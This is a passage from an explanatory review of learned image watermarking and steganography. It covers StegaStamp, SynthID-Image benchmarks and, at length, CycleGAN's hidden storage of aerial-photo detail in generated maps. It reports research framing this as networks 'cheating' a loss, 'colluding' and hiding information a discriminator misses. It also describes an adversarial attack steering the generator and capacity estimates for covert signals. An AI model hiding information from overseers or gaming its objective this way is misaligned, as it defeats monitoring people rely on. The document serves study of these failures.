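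*TIACam* (2026), which also proposes a rival method, retested StegaStamp with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. For 100-bit messages, StegaStamp read 91.3% of the bits correctly from prints and 91.2% from screens. The drop from the darkroom result is small, but it greatly reduces the chance of recovering a whole message. At 91.3%, if errors are independent, fewer than one message in ten would have few enough errors for StegaStamp's code to correct. A phone user could still recover the message by trying several frames.

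### Marking AI-generated images

Most recent work on learned watermarks aims instead to record that an AI system made an image. The industry standard C2PA attaches a record of origin to the file as metadata, but metadata often gets lost by accident. A watermark in the pixels can stay with the image and lead back to the record, much as StegaStamp's hidden link leads to a web page. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) traces the learned methods for this task from HiDDeN through StegaStamp to TrustMark, which can mark images of any resolution.

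The largest documented system is Google's. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report that it has marked more than ten billion images and video frames. They describe it as an encoder and decoder design that follows earlier systems, including StegaStamp and the networks of Hayes and Danezis. Jamie Hayes is also one of the main developers of Google's system.

Gowal and colleagues use a training objective that resembles StegaStamp's, but it sets a limit on the visible difference instead of adding it to the loss. The mark must be invisible, but its presence no longer has to be secret, since companies announce that they mark their images. Gowal and colleagues test invisibility by showing team members the original and marked versions side by side, because they don't trust computed measures such as PSNR to establish it. They aim for team members to pick out the marked version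 only about half the time.

SynthID-Image adds its mark after another program has finished the picture. This takes some time and reduces image quality somewhat, but it lets one decoder check the output of every current or future Google image generator. Other developers build the mark into the generator. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) first trains a separate watermarking network, then trains the generator to reproduce its effect. The method can place the mark in the generator's latent, a compact array of numbers from which the generator produces the pixels. Without a graphics card, marking the latent took 17 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the pixels. In one comparison, average bit accuracy was 94% for the latent and 97% for pixels.

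### StegaStamp in a recent benchmark

Gowal and colleagues tested StegaStamp's published networks against newer systems on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 30 common alterations. They measured how often each system recognised its own mark at a 0.1% false-alarm rate under the most severe alterations. The newer systems included SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, and WAM, from Meta's researchers, which was the best of the others overall.

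| Alteration | StegaStamp | WAM | SynthID-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 99.98% |
| Reduced quality | 100% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Colour | 99.95% | 81.3% | 100% |
| Spatial | 25% | 84.3% | 99.98% |
| Several at once | 50% | 96.1% | 99.96% |
| All 30 | 72% | 90.6% | 99.98% |

StegaStamp still withstands noise, loss of quality and colour changes as well as any method in the test. Nearly all its failures come from geometric changes. Training moved the picture's corners by at most 10%, and the decoder is designed for pictures that a detector has already located and straightened, so it was not trained to handle larger geometric changes.

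Recognising a mark takes far fewer correct bits than reading a message. An unmarked image should match a known 100-bit message in about 50 places by chance, and fewer than one in a thousand such images would match in 66 or more. StegaStamp averaged only 62% bit accuracy after spatial changes, which explains why it recognised so few of those images.

Researchers disagree about whether to rely on that calculation. *Pixel Seal* (2025) describes a current system that, like StegaStamp, can add a learned residual to the image. The paper treats the calculation as an advantage of multi-bit watermarks because it gives a false-alarm rate without careful calibration on unmarked images. The calculation assumes that a decoder given an unmarked image produces every message equally often. Gowal and colleagues consider such assumptions misleading at very low false-alarm rates and set their thresholds by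 running the decoders on large sets of real images. Their approach seems safer for a service that checks a billion pictures, where even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would mean a million false alarms.

Gowal and colleagues also asked people to look for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated images, with and without each system's mark. StegaStamp added visible flaws more often than any other system, and the researchers attribute its strong results in several categories to this heavier mark. Computed measures predicted viewers' judgments poorly. For example, one version of TrustMark scored well on those measures but badly with viewers.

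Google ran this benchmark on its own product, so the near-perfect scores for SynthID-O need independent confirmation. A mark that survives everyday alterations may also still fail against someone who is trying to defeat it. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) says that SynthID-Image strikes a practical balance between image quality and robustness but has no provable security. Gowal and colleagues themselves call perfect security impossible and say they aim to make attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

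## CycleGAN: aerial photographs stored inside generated maps

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which redraws pictures from one collection in the style of another, such as horses as zebras or aerial photographs as street maps. Unlike the systems described so far, CycleGAN is not given a message to hide. Later that year, however, researchers at Stanford and Google found that its maps contained invisible details of the photographs.

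### Two collections without matching pairs

An earlier system by some of the same researchers, pix2pix, learned from matched pairs, such as an aerial photograph and a map of the same streets. For many tasks no such pairs exist. For example, there are no photographs of zebras in exactly the same poses as a given set of horses, and no colour photographs of the scenes Monet painted as he saw them. CycleGAN needs only two unmatched collections, such as 939 photographs of horses and 1,177 of zebras.

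CycleGAN trains two generators, networks that produce images. In the map task, F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). (These letters follow the later study of the hidden signal. Zhu, Park and colleagues swap F and G.) One discriminator learns to tell real maps from the ones F makes, and a second learns to tell real photographs from the ones G makes.

The discriminators alone don't determine the translation. The map discriminator receives a map without the photograph it came from, so it can check whether the map looks real but not whether it shows the right streets. F could match photographs with maps at random and still pass that check. It could also produce the same convincing map for every photograph. Zhu, Park and colleagues say this failure, called mode collapse, often happened in practice.

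Their remedy was to require a round trip. They compare it to translating a sentence from English to French and back, which should return the original sentence. A photograph that goes through F and then G should likewise come back as it was, and so should a map that goes through G and then F. The cycle-consistency loss penalises any difference:

cycle-consistency loss = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ over photographs + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁ over maps

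The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. F and G train together to minimise

total loss = map discriminator term + photograph discriminator term + 10 × cycle-consistency loss

Each discriminator learns to score real images as 1 and generated images as 0, and the generators learn to bring the scores of their images up to 1. The cycle-consistency loss compares only the original image with its reconstruction, so only a discriminator constrains the image in between. Zhu, Park and colleagues tried replacing this pixel-by-pixel comparison with a discriminator, but saw no improvement.

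For images of 256 by 256 pixels, each generator shrinks its input to a grid of 64 by 64 positions, applies nine residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its own input, and enlarges the result to full size. The discriminators evaluate overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels instead of the whole image. They train on real images and a store of 50 earlier generated images. The store makes training more stable, and Eve, in Hayes and Danezis's system, did not have one.

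Zhu, Park and colleagues point out that each round trip is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate representation. Here that representation has to look like a picture from the other collection, whereas in an ordinary autoencoder it can be any set of numbers.

### What the round trip enforced

The round trip was supposed to make the translation preserve meaning. If G has to rebuild a photograph from a map, the map should have its roads and parks in the right places. Zhu, Park and colleagues tested how much each part of the loss contributed by having networks label street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. People had already labelled every pixel in these photographs as road, car, building and so on. The last column shows overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged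 over the kinds of object.

| Training | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle-consistency loss only | 10% | 0.02 |
| Discriminators only | 53% | 0.07 |
| Both (CycleGAN) | 58% | 0.16 |
| pix2pix, trained on matched pairs | 85% | 0.32 |

The cycle-consistency loss was nearly useless alone. If F and G both copied their input unchanged, every round trip would be perfect but nothing would be translated. With only the discriminators, the system produced the same label image for every photograph. It still got 53% of the pixels right, probably because most street scenes have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Adding the cycle-consistency loss made the output depend on the photograph and more than doubled its overlap with the correct labels.

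However, an output can depend on the photograph without being a correct translation of it. Zhu, Park and colleagues report that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. If F labels every tree as a building and G turns those labels back into trees, the reconstruction is perfect, so the cycle-consistency loss does not rise. The loss requires that G can recover the photograph, but it does not constrain how the label image or map represents it.

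The map task used 1,096 training images from Google Maps, taken in and around New York City. Matching pairs were available, which made testing easier, but CycleGAN did not use the pairing. Paid participants saw a real and a generated image side by side and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the generated map in 23% of trials and the generated photograph in 27%; guessing at random would give 50%. None of the four rival methods that also trained without pairs exceeded 3%.

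Zhu, Park and colleagues also found that the reconstructions were very close to the original images, even for photographs kept out of training, and even when one collection was much more varied than the other, as with aerial photographs and maps. They presented this as evidence that the cycle-consistency loss worked, and did not ask how a map could hold enough information to rebuild the photograph.

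### Dots on a white roof

In December 2017, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler took up that question in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 200 in the original work. They then gave F a photograph it had not trained on and passed the resulting map to G.

The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The same area was plain grey in the map, but the dots reappeared in exactly the same pattern in G's reconstruction.

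A plain grey area in a street map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, so a network working from the visible map alone could only draw a plausible roof. G couldn't have memorised this roof, because the photograph was new to it. G received only the map, so the map must have contained the details of the roof. Chu and colleagues saw the same thing with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other image collections, though they give no counts.

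Although the maps looked normal, the reconstructed photographs revealed the hidden signal because they contained detail that the visible maps lacked. This check needs no steganalysis, but it does need G, because the signal is only apparent in G's output.

The hidden signal was harder to find in CycleGAN's maps than in images from systems built to hide data. Baluja could subtract the cover image from the encoded image and amplify the residual. CycleGAN has no cover image, because F draws the map and the signal in one step. Subtracting a real map of the same streets would not help much, since the difference would be full of roads F drew slightly wrong, so Chu and colleagues had to use less direct methods.

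### Raising the contrast

They began by increasing the contrast of a generated map with adaptive histogram equalisation, a standard technique that adjusts each pixel's value according to its rank among the values around it. In a grey area where values run only from 230 to 233, it spreads those four levels over a much wider range, so differences that were invisible become obvious.

Equalisation revealed a dense, fine pattern in the flat areas of the generated map. Because equalisation exaggerates any variation, the pattern alone would prove little, so Chu and colleagues also equalised a real map from the training set. The generated map appeared to have a high-frequency signal that the real one lacked.

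This comparison shows where information could be hidden, but not that the pattern carries any. F enlarges a 64-by-64 grid to full size, and networks that enlarge images often add fine textures whatever the picture shows, so the extra pattern could have been a by-product of that step. To find out whether G used the pattern, Chu and colleagues had to change the map and see what happened to the reconstruction.

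### Adding noise to the map

They added random noise z to the generated map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

The average is over photographs x and random draws of noise, and Chu and colleagues estimated it from 50 aerial photographs. V compares G's output from the noisy map with its output from the clean map, not with the original photograph. If G relied only on visible roads, parks and buildings, faint noise should barely change its output, and V should stay low.

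The researchers varied two properties of the noise. Its amplitude ε is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Its spatial correlation σ determines how similar the noise is at neighbouring pixels. Low correlation produces a fine grain because each pixel changes almost independently, while higher correlation produces soft blotches because whole patches become lighter or darker together.

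V came close to its maximum once the noise amplitude reached 3/256, or about 3 levels out of 255, and raising the amplitude further had little additional effect on the reconstruction. Noise with an amplitude of 3/256 leaves the map with a PSNR of about 39 dB, and Chu and colleagues describe a change of this size as imperceptible.

Random noise this weak rarely disturbs a network so badly, because its effects mostly cancel. But G has to recover thousands of details from the map, while HiDDeN's decoder reads only 30 bits, so G can probably average away much less of the noise. G was also trained without a noise layer.

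The spatial correlation of the noise mattered just as much. V fell quickly as the correlation increased, and reached its minimum by σ = 2, presumably measured in pixels. Noise in blotches only slightly wider than a pixel therefore barely changed the reconstruction, while fine-grained noise ruined it. G depends on how each pixel differs from its neighbours, so small changes in the brightness of a whole patch have little effect. Chu and colleagues note that the task requires this. The map consists mostly of broad, even areas, and G has to recover the hidden signal whatever the map shows.

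Together, the two results indicate that most of the information G needs is in a faint, high-frequency signal, but they do not measure how much information that is. V measures any change in the output, so a roof that shifts colour can add as much to it as a missing row of trees. Chu and colleagues write that the majority of the information about the photograph seems to be in the hidden signal, but V cannot be used to calculate that share. G may still use the visible map despite its low sensitivity to blotches, because soft blotches leave the roads and parks recognisable.

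### Saving the map as a JPEG

Chu and colleagues also found that saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. They report this in one sentence and don't give the quality setting or describe what G produced instead.

The result is unsurprising because JPEG rounds cosine coefficients. In a flat area, a fine pattern of about 3 levels typically produces coefficients about 3 in size. With steps of 10 or more, as in the standard's sample table, JPEG would round most of those to zero and leave the area flat. A high quality setting uses smaller steps, so it might have preserved part of the signal.

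Saving the map in a lossless format would alter it much less. Rounding each value to a whole number introduces a typical error of 0.3 levels, a tenth of the amplitude at which V levelled off. The signal may well survive that, although Chu and colleagues do not report testing this.

Noise adds a new pattern to the map, so G's output might have changed because G responded to that pattern, not because the noise covered up useful information. The JPEG result helps distinguish these explanations because JPEG compression mostly removes fine detail. The reconstruction failed without that detail, although the roads and parks were still visible.

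G can also draw photographs without the hidden signal, since it trained on real maps too, and these contain no hidden photograph. Participants in the study by Zhu, Park and colleagues mistook the photographs G made from real maps for genuine ones in about a quarter of trials. G has to invent the roofs and trees when it works from a real map, but it can reproduce the actual ones from a map made by F.

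### Editing trees into a photograph

Noise and compression damage the signal indiscriminately. Chu and colleagues also changed it in a controlled way, by changing the photograph it came from. They took an aerial photograph x with a grass field and edited a tree onto the grass. They made a second version with the tree in a different place. F turned all three pictures into maps, and subtracting the original map from the other two gave the change that each tree had caused:

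Δ′ = F(photograph with the first tree) − F(x)

Δ″ = F(photograph with the second tree) − F(x)

These differences are the nearest thing CycleGAN has to a residual. They isolate what F wrote into the map on account of one tree.

Δ′ extended far beyond the place where the tree stood, which surprised Chu and colleagues. Any network of this design could produce some of this spread. F's filters let each pixel of the map depend on an area more than 160 pixels wide in the 256-pixel-wide photograph. The network also rescales its features by their average and variation over the whole image, so an edit in one corner can slightly alter every pixel. The spread shows that F does not simply store each detail at its own location, but a distant pixel may have changed without giving G any information about the tree.

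Chu and colleagues then added both changes to the original map and gave G the result, F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″. F had never produced this map. Adding only Δ′ would not have been a test, because F(x) + Δ′ is the map F made from the first edited photograph. G's reconstruction contained both trees in the right places, with no unexpected artefacts.

This is the clearest evidence that the signal causes the details to appear, because the researchers put a pattern into the map and the object it came from appeared in the photograph. It also shows that G's response depends on the form of the change. Random noise of a few levels wrecks its output, while a faint change in a form that F produces adds one tree and leaves everything else alone.

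Chu and colleagues explain the result by the small size of the changes. For a small enough change, the output of almost any smooth function changes in proportion, and the effects of two changes add up:

G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + effect of Δ′ + effect of Δ″

The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the changes. The researchers checked the approximation by multiplying Δ′ and Δ″ by various factors, and found that G's output changed roughly in proportion. So the additivity is better evidence of how faint the changes are than of how F and G represent a tree. Any network that responds smoothly would behave this way if the changes were small enough.

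In a last variation, Chu and colleagues added Δ′ to the map of an entirely different photograph. G did not necessarily draw a tree, and sometimes it produced artefacts instead. This is consistent with the approximation, because the effect of a small change depends on the map it is added to.

The pattern for a tree is therefore not a symbol that someone could look up. In this respect CycleGAN's signal is closer to Baluja's code than to UDH's patterns, which work on any cover. Chu and colleagues call what F and G learned an encoding scheme. The tree experiment supports that description insofar as F writes details and G recovers them, but it doesn't provide rules for reading the signal without G. It also tested only one kind of object in two positions.

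Despite the failure on other maps, G can also draw from patterns that F did not write. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to calculate a separate faint pattern for each starting map. With these patterns, they could make G produce a chosen photograph from virtually any map. The experiment helps explain why training arrived at a hidden signal. Other researchers later measured how much information such signals hold.

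### From accident to cheating

Chu and Zhmoginov (2017) presented a version of the work, under the same title, at a NIPS workshop called "Machine Deception". The first outside reports were sober. In *Generative steganography, automated data fuzzing with imgaug*, the December 2017 issue of his newsletter Import AI, Clark summarised the finding in two paragraphs headed "Accidental steganography with CycleGAN". He wrote of "surprising information storage techniques" and did not accuse the system of anything.

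The story reached a wider public a year later, through Devin Coldewey's article on the technology site TechCrunch, headlined "This clever AI hid data from its creator to cheat at its appointed task" (quoted in UnHerd, 2019). The Daily Mail followed with a similar headline that put "cheat" in capitals. Other headlines included Hackaday's *Cheating AI Caught Hiding Data Using Steganography* (2019) and Techzine's *Smart AI hid makers’ data to cheat on its tasks*.

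The word "cheat" appears in the paper as well as in the headlines. Chu and colleagues write that "the model learns to cheat by encoding information into imperceptible elements". They are discussing the training objective, which they suspect is too easy to satisfy, and they suggest a more sophisticated cycle-consistency loss. The headlines described a machine deceiving its makers, although no human viewer had any part in the training.

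Some of the coverage also got facts wrong. Techzine reported that the researchers discovered the problem while trying to speed up the conversion of satellite images into maps, but the paper describes no such project. Chu and colleagues trained an existing system on an existing kind of data to study how it behaved. Techzine also said that the system had not learned to make a map from a photograph. In fact, it had learned to do this well enough to fool participants in nearly a quarter of the original trials, and it added the hidden signal to the visible translation.

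Coldewey's article was more careful than its headline. He argued that the machine had found a workaround because it was not smart enough to do the real job, and that computers do exactly what people ask of them. UnHerd agreed that the machine had not been sneaky and blamed such results on whoever writes the instructions. Its description of the training as generating a vast number of solutions and discarding those that failed was less accurate. Gradient descent adjusts a single pair of generators, so the signal could build up gradually.

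*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the CycleGAN case among 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them, and treats it as collusion between two networks that share an incentive. According to the paper, the generator hides a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph in the map. The 2017 experiments support a weaker claim. G recovered fine details such as the dots on the roof, and its reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, but Chu and colleagues did not measure how complete the stored copy was.

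## Why CycleGAN's training produced the hidden signal

Chu and colleagues trace the hidden signal to a conflict in CycleGAN's loss. An aerial photograph contains much more detail than a street map, so the same map can fit many different photographs. The cycle-consistency loss requires G to rebuild the exact original photograph from F's map, while the map discriminator penalises F for drawing anything that looks out of place in a map. A faint signal in the map can satisfy both requirements, provided the discriminator does not detect it and G learns to amplify it.

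### More photographs than maps

Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs and two equally likely maps, with four photographs fitting each map. If F always produces one of the two real maps, G can recover the right photograph only a quarter of the time. If F can produce four slightly different versions of each map, one for each photograph, G can recover the right photograph every time.

Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify something. Here it is 3 bits for a photograph and 1 bit for a map. Someone who has the map is still uncertain about the photograph, and this remaining uncertainty, H(photograph | map), can never be smaller than the difference between the two:

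H(photograph | map) ≥ H(photograph) − H(map)

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *ALICE*, proved that the cycle-consistency loss can never be smaller than this remaining uncertainty. In their version, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that G assigns to the original photograph when it receives the map. CycleGAN's G produces a single image instead of probabilities, but adding up absolute pixel differences amounts to the same thing, apart from a scale and a constant, if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Together the two results give

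cycle-consistency loss ≥ H(photograph | map) ≥ H(photograph) − H(map)

If F's maps were statistically identical to real ones, the loss could not fall below the gap on the right. It can fall further only if F's maps contain more information than real maps.

Zhu, Park and colleagues assumed that the two translations should be bijections, meaning that each photograph matches exactly one map and vice versa. *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* (2019) points out that this assumption suits horses and zebras, which are about equally complex, but not photographs and label images. *An Asymmetric Cycle-Consistency Loss for Dealing with Many-to-One Mappings in Image Translation* (2020), a study of thigh scans, concludes that CycleGAN's cycle-consistency loss forces the generator to leave unwanted remnants of the source image in its output.

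The difference in information may not fully explain the hidden signal, because signs of one also appeared in a later experiment with collections whose images correspond one to one.

### Why a plausible roof is not enough

When G receives a real map, it fills in the missing information with a likely roof. If it did the same during the cycle, the cycle-consistency loss would penalise any roof that didn't match the original, because the loss compares pixels.

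Suppose a tenth of the pixels on a white roof are black, with white counted as 1 and black as 0. If G draws the roof plain white, the average error is 0.1 per pixel. If G draws the right number of black pixels in random places, it misses most of the real ones and adds others where the roof should be white, so the error rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The second roof looks more realistic, but no discriminator checks the reconstruction, so the loss doesn't reward that realism. The error falls to zero only if G puts the black pixels in the right places, which it can do only if the map contains their positions.

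### What the discriminator misses

The map discriminator should have penalized such storage. When Chu and colleagues enhanced the contrast, they found a fine pattern in a generated map that was missing from a real one, so there was a difference a detector could learn. The discriminator's small field of view does not explain why it failed to prevent the storage, since a fine pattern fits easily into a patch of 70 by 70 pixels.

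Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest that the discriminator's task may be too hard because it never receives a real and a generated image of the same content. It has to learn what real maps look like in general, then detect pixel values that are off by a few levels in a map of a different place. HiDDeN's discriminator had an easier task because it trained on both the cover and the encoded version of each picture.

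Another possible explanation is the weighting of the losses. CycleGAN multiplies the cycle-consistency loss by 10, so a better reconstruction can lower the total loss even if the discriminator's score gets somewhat worse. The discriminator may therefore have detected part of the signal without penalising it enough for training to remove it. Chu and colleagues do not report the discriminator's scores, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

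### A toy model

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows why the signal can be so faint. Let s be the visible map and t the photographic detail that the map ought to leave out, scaled so that its typical size is 1. F adds a faint copy of the detail to the map:

map = s + e·t

Here e is the amplitude of the signal, in levels out of 255. If G can work out s, it recovers the detail by subtracting s and dividing by e:

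t = (map − s) / e

Without noise, this works equally well whether e is 10 levels or a thousandth of a level. A smaller e makes the discriminator's task harder without making the reconstruction worse, so the loss is lowest when e is as small as possible. However, e can't reach zero, because then the map would contain no detail to recover.

If random noise of typical size n is added to the map, G divides the noise by e along with the signal, so the error in the recovered detail is about n/e. Rounding to whole numbers produces noise of about 0.29 levels. When e is 1 level, the error is 0.29, and G recovers the detail fairly well. When e is 0.1 levels, the error is 2.9, nearly three times the size of the detail.

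Suppose the discriminator's penalty grows with the square of the amplitude, as c·e² for some constant c. Keeping CycleGAN's weight of 10 on the reconstruction, the two costs add up to

loss = c·e² + 10·n/e

which is lowest when e is the cube root of 5n/c. More noise raises the best amplitude, and eight times as much noise doubles it. A stricter discriminator, with a larger c, lowers it. If the noise and the penalty are both large enough, storing the detail costs more than it saves, and G does better to ignore the signal and draw a blank roof.

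HiDDeN's results fit this pattern, since its encoder changed brightness several times as much when it trained with simulated JPEG compression as when it trained without damage. CycleGAN's training did not damage F's output before passing it to G. It did not even round the pixel values to whole levels, because it passed them as floating-point numbers, which computers usually store to about seven significant digits.

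Under the model, e could then shrink almost to nothing, yet Chu and colleagues had to add noise of about 3 levels before the disruption of G's output levelled off. One likely reason is that the pressure on F to shrink e fades once the discriminator no longer detects the signal. Another is that G is not given s and has to estimate it from the map, and any error in that estimate is also divided by e. The need to estimate s would favour fine patterns, because a map consists mostly of even areas, where G can estimate s by averaging neighbouring pixels.

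Dividing by a small number also makes G sensitive to disturbances of its input. In the toy model, G multiplies a disturbance of the map by 1/e. *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* describes the cycle-consistency loss as pushing CycleGAN towards an ill-conditioned point, where small disturbances of the input produce large changes in the output.

### How much a map could hold

The standard formula for a noisy channel gives a rough idea of how much detail such a signal could store:

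bits per value = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

A signal with a typical size of 1 level has a variance of 1. If the map is saved with whole-number values, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −½ and ½ and have a variance of 1/12. The signal's variance is 12 times as large, which gives ½ log₂(1 + 12), or about 1.85 bits per value. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which gives about 364,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes.

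That is about a quarter of the photograph's uncompressed size, but at 5.6 bits per pixel, it is more than JPEG files commonly use. A near-perfect copy could therefore fit into a change that a person would probably not notice.

The estimate assumes that the signal's values are independent and follow a bell curve, that rounding errors behave like independent random noise, and that the two networks use an ideal code. It also assumes that the discriminator tolerates a signal of 1 level, that G can separate the signal from the map, and that no value is already at its minimum or maximum, where it can move in only one direction.

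Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) checked similar figures in *We Can Hide More Bits*, using a hand-designed code. The code moves each value down by 1, leaves it alone or moves it up by 1, so each value holds log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It stored 311,616 bits in a plain grey image of the same size at 48 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1 level. They calculate a limit of roughly 600,000 bits at 40 dB, where the formula above gives 620,000.

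They also estimated how many bits a decoder would lose by not knowing the original image. An existing compression network can describe a 256-by-256 image with 10,240 bits, so a decoder that also has to work out the original image should lose at most about that many. This would reduce the estimate for the map by less than 3%. The loss is greater for values at black or white, up to 1 bit each, which matters for maps with large white areas.

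Trained networks fall far short of these limits. Petrov and colleagues retrained Video Seal, a recent watermarking system, to hide messages in a single grey image with no damage. It learned to store 512 bits perfectly, but at 1,024 bits it read only about 90% of them correctly. When they retrained it on an image of 32 by 32 pixels, it again stored 512 bits. The larger image has room for 64 squares of that size, which together would hold 32,768 bits.

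This suggests that networks store more when each part of an image holds its own data, and F may do something similar. In the tree experiment, the change to the map spread far beyond the tree, but G still drew the tree after Chu and colleagues masked out the distant part of the change. So F had stored enough data near the tree for G to reconstruct it. It is unknown how many of the 45 kilobytes F uses.

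### A separate place for the missing detail

If F hides detail because the map has no separate place for it, adding one should weaken the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, where F could store the detail without hiding it, so that G would not have to amplify its input as much.

*Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) tested a related idea with almost 50,000 photographs of shoes and a line drawing of each. A drawing does not show a shoe's colour, so many shoes fit one drawing. Its system adds a network that compares the shoe with the generated drawing and produces a code for what the drawing leaves out. The generator that rebuilds the shoe receives both the drawing and the code.

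For comparison, they trained a version of CycleGAN whose generators received random numbers instead of this code. When it turned a real drawing into a shoe, different random numbers produced shoes of different colours. When it started from a drawing that it had made from a photograph, five different sets of random numbers all produced the same shoe, in the photograph's colours. The colours must have come from the drawing, although they were not visible in it.

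The cycle-consistency loss explains this behaviour. It required every set of random numbers to reproduce the same original shoe, so the generator did best by ignoring the numbers whenever the drawing contained a hidden signal. It therefore processed generated drawings differently from real ones. Almahairi and colleagues call this undesirable, partly because what the system learns from generated drawings may not help it with real ones.

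Almahairi and colleagues then added increasing amounts of noise to the generated drawings. The system with the separate code reconstructed shoes more reliably than the version with random numbers, as the information explanation predicts. The evidence is limited to one set of images, and the improvement was partial. They conclude that some of the hidden information had moved from the drawing into the code, which leaves open how much remained in the drawing.

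### Making G draw a chosen photograph

If G amplifies faint patterns, it should be possible to control its output by writing such a pattern into any map. Chu and colleagues tested this with an adversarial attack. They chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated starting map, and kept G's weights fixed. They then used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of the map until G's output resembled the target:

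y* = the map y that minimises ‖G(y) − x*‖

Virtually any starting map could be altered so that G, the network that turns maps into photographs, produced a chosen photograph from it. The altered map looked identical to the original. The published images show the difference between the two maps amplified, because it is otherwise invisible.

The toy model explains only part of this result. In that model, replacing one set of details with another should require a change of about e times the difference between them, which is small if e is small. But the roads in s would remain, whereas here the target photograph was unrelated to the starting map. The faint signal can evidently override the visible streets as well as supply details missing from them.

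Chu and colleagues point out that the cycle-consistency loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, has the same form as the attack's objective. The attack adjusts the pixels of one map until G produces a particular photograph from it, while CycleGAN's training adjusts F's weights until F can produce a suitable map for any photograph in a single pass. Because gradient descent so readily finds pixel patterns that make G produce a given photograph, they think training almost certainly led F to generate such patterns too.

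In an ordinary attack, the target network is either fixed or trained to resist. Here G's weights also change to reduce the reconstruction error, so training makes G more responsive to the patterns F writes. Chu and colleagues describe G as "cooperating" in the attack, and they found that the change they needed to make to a map shrank as training went on. In the toy model, this corresponds to e falling and G's amplification, 1/e, rising.

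Adversarial examples exist for most neural networks, so the attack alone would not show that cycle-consistency was responsible. The shrinking change is better evidence, though Chu and colleagues give no figures for it. They also cite earlier attacks that required noticeable changes to the input. Those attacks were on variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. A generator of G's design trained without the cycle-consistency loss would have been a closer comparison, but they do not report one.

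"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" recommends changing the loss before using CycleGAN in a serious application, since an attacker could otherwise make it produce an image of their choosing. The paper extends the warning to other training methods that pass one network's output through a second network before calculating the loss, because the first network may lower the loss by exploiting the second one's sensitivity to faint patterns.

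### CycleGAN's loss beside HiDDeN's

A system designed to hide data needs a loss with one term that rewards recovering the data and another that penalises visible changes. CycleGAN's loss contains both, although its designers included them for other reasons.

| | HiDDeN | CycleGAN, from photograph to map and back |
|---|---|---|
| Network that writes the data | encoder | F |
| Network that reads it | decoder | G |
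| Data to recover | random bits | the photograph |
| Recovery term | squared error in the bits | absolute error in the pixels |
| Invisibility terms | squared change to the cover image, and a discriminator | map discriminator |
| Damage between the networks | optional noise layer | none |

In both systems, the reading network's errors train the writing network, so nobody has to specify where or how to store the information. CycleGAN's networks swap these roles on the round trip from map to photograph and back. A photograph can easily show where the roads are, so training in this direction creates less pressure to hide anything.

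Nobody specified a message for CycleGAN, so training determined what the hidden signal had to contain. G can infer part of a photograph from the visible map, including the position of the roads, and the signal has to supply the rest. HiDDeN, by contrast, drew every bit of its message at random, so the decoder could not guess the message from the picture.

CycleGAN has no cover image, so its loss also has no term that compares the map with an unaltered version. F can therefore store information in visible details too, such as the exact position of a road or the outline of a park, as long as the map looks realistic. Tests with faint noise would not reveal this.

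The losses used to train CycleGAN and HiDDeN reward a durable code only if something damages the image during training. This is why JPEG compression made the hidden data unreadable for both CycleGAN and the HiDDeN system trained without such damage.

### "Hiding" and "cheating"

Chu and colleagues put both "hide" and "cheat" in quotation marks, and the comparison with HiDDeN helps to show how far each word applies.

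The map hides information in the sense that a viewer does not see it, but no term in CycleGAN's loss refers to human viewers. Only the discriminator restricts how F can store the photograph in the map, so if it had been insensitive to bright red dots, F could have used those. People miss the real signal because it is faint and fine, properties that also happen to keep the discriminator's penalty low.

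HiDDeN's loss, like CycleGAN's, does not refer to people. Its designers wanted the message to be invisible and chose the pixel distance and the discriminator as substitutes for a human observer. The two systems learn in much the same way but differ in what their designers intended.

"Cheating" normally means breaking a rule for an advantage. The only rule in CycleGAN's training was the loss, and F and G reduced it as intended. But they failed to meet an expectation that the loss did not express. Chu and colleagues describe it as a hope that the photograph's information would be encoded "semantically", in the visible elements of the map.

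The word does point to a real problem, however. Bashkirova and colleagues, who also write that CycleGAN "cheats", show a street scene in which it labels a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructs the car perfectly. The reconstruction was supposed to confirm that the labels were right, but it succeeded even though they were wrong. Anyone who relied on the cycle-consistency loss to judge the translation would have been misled.

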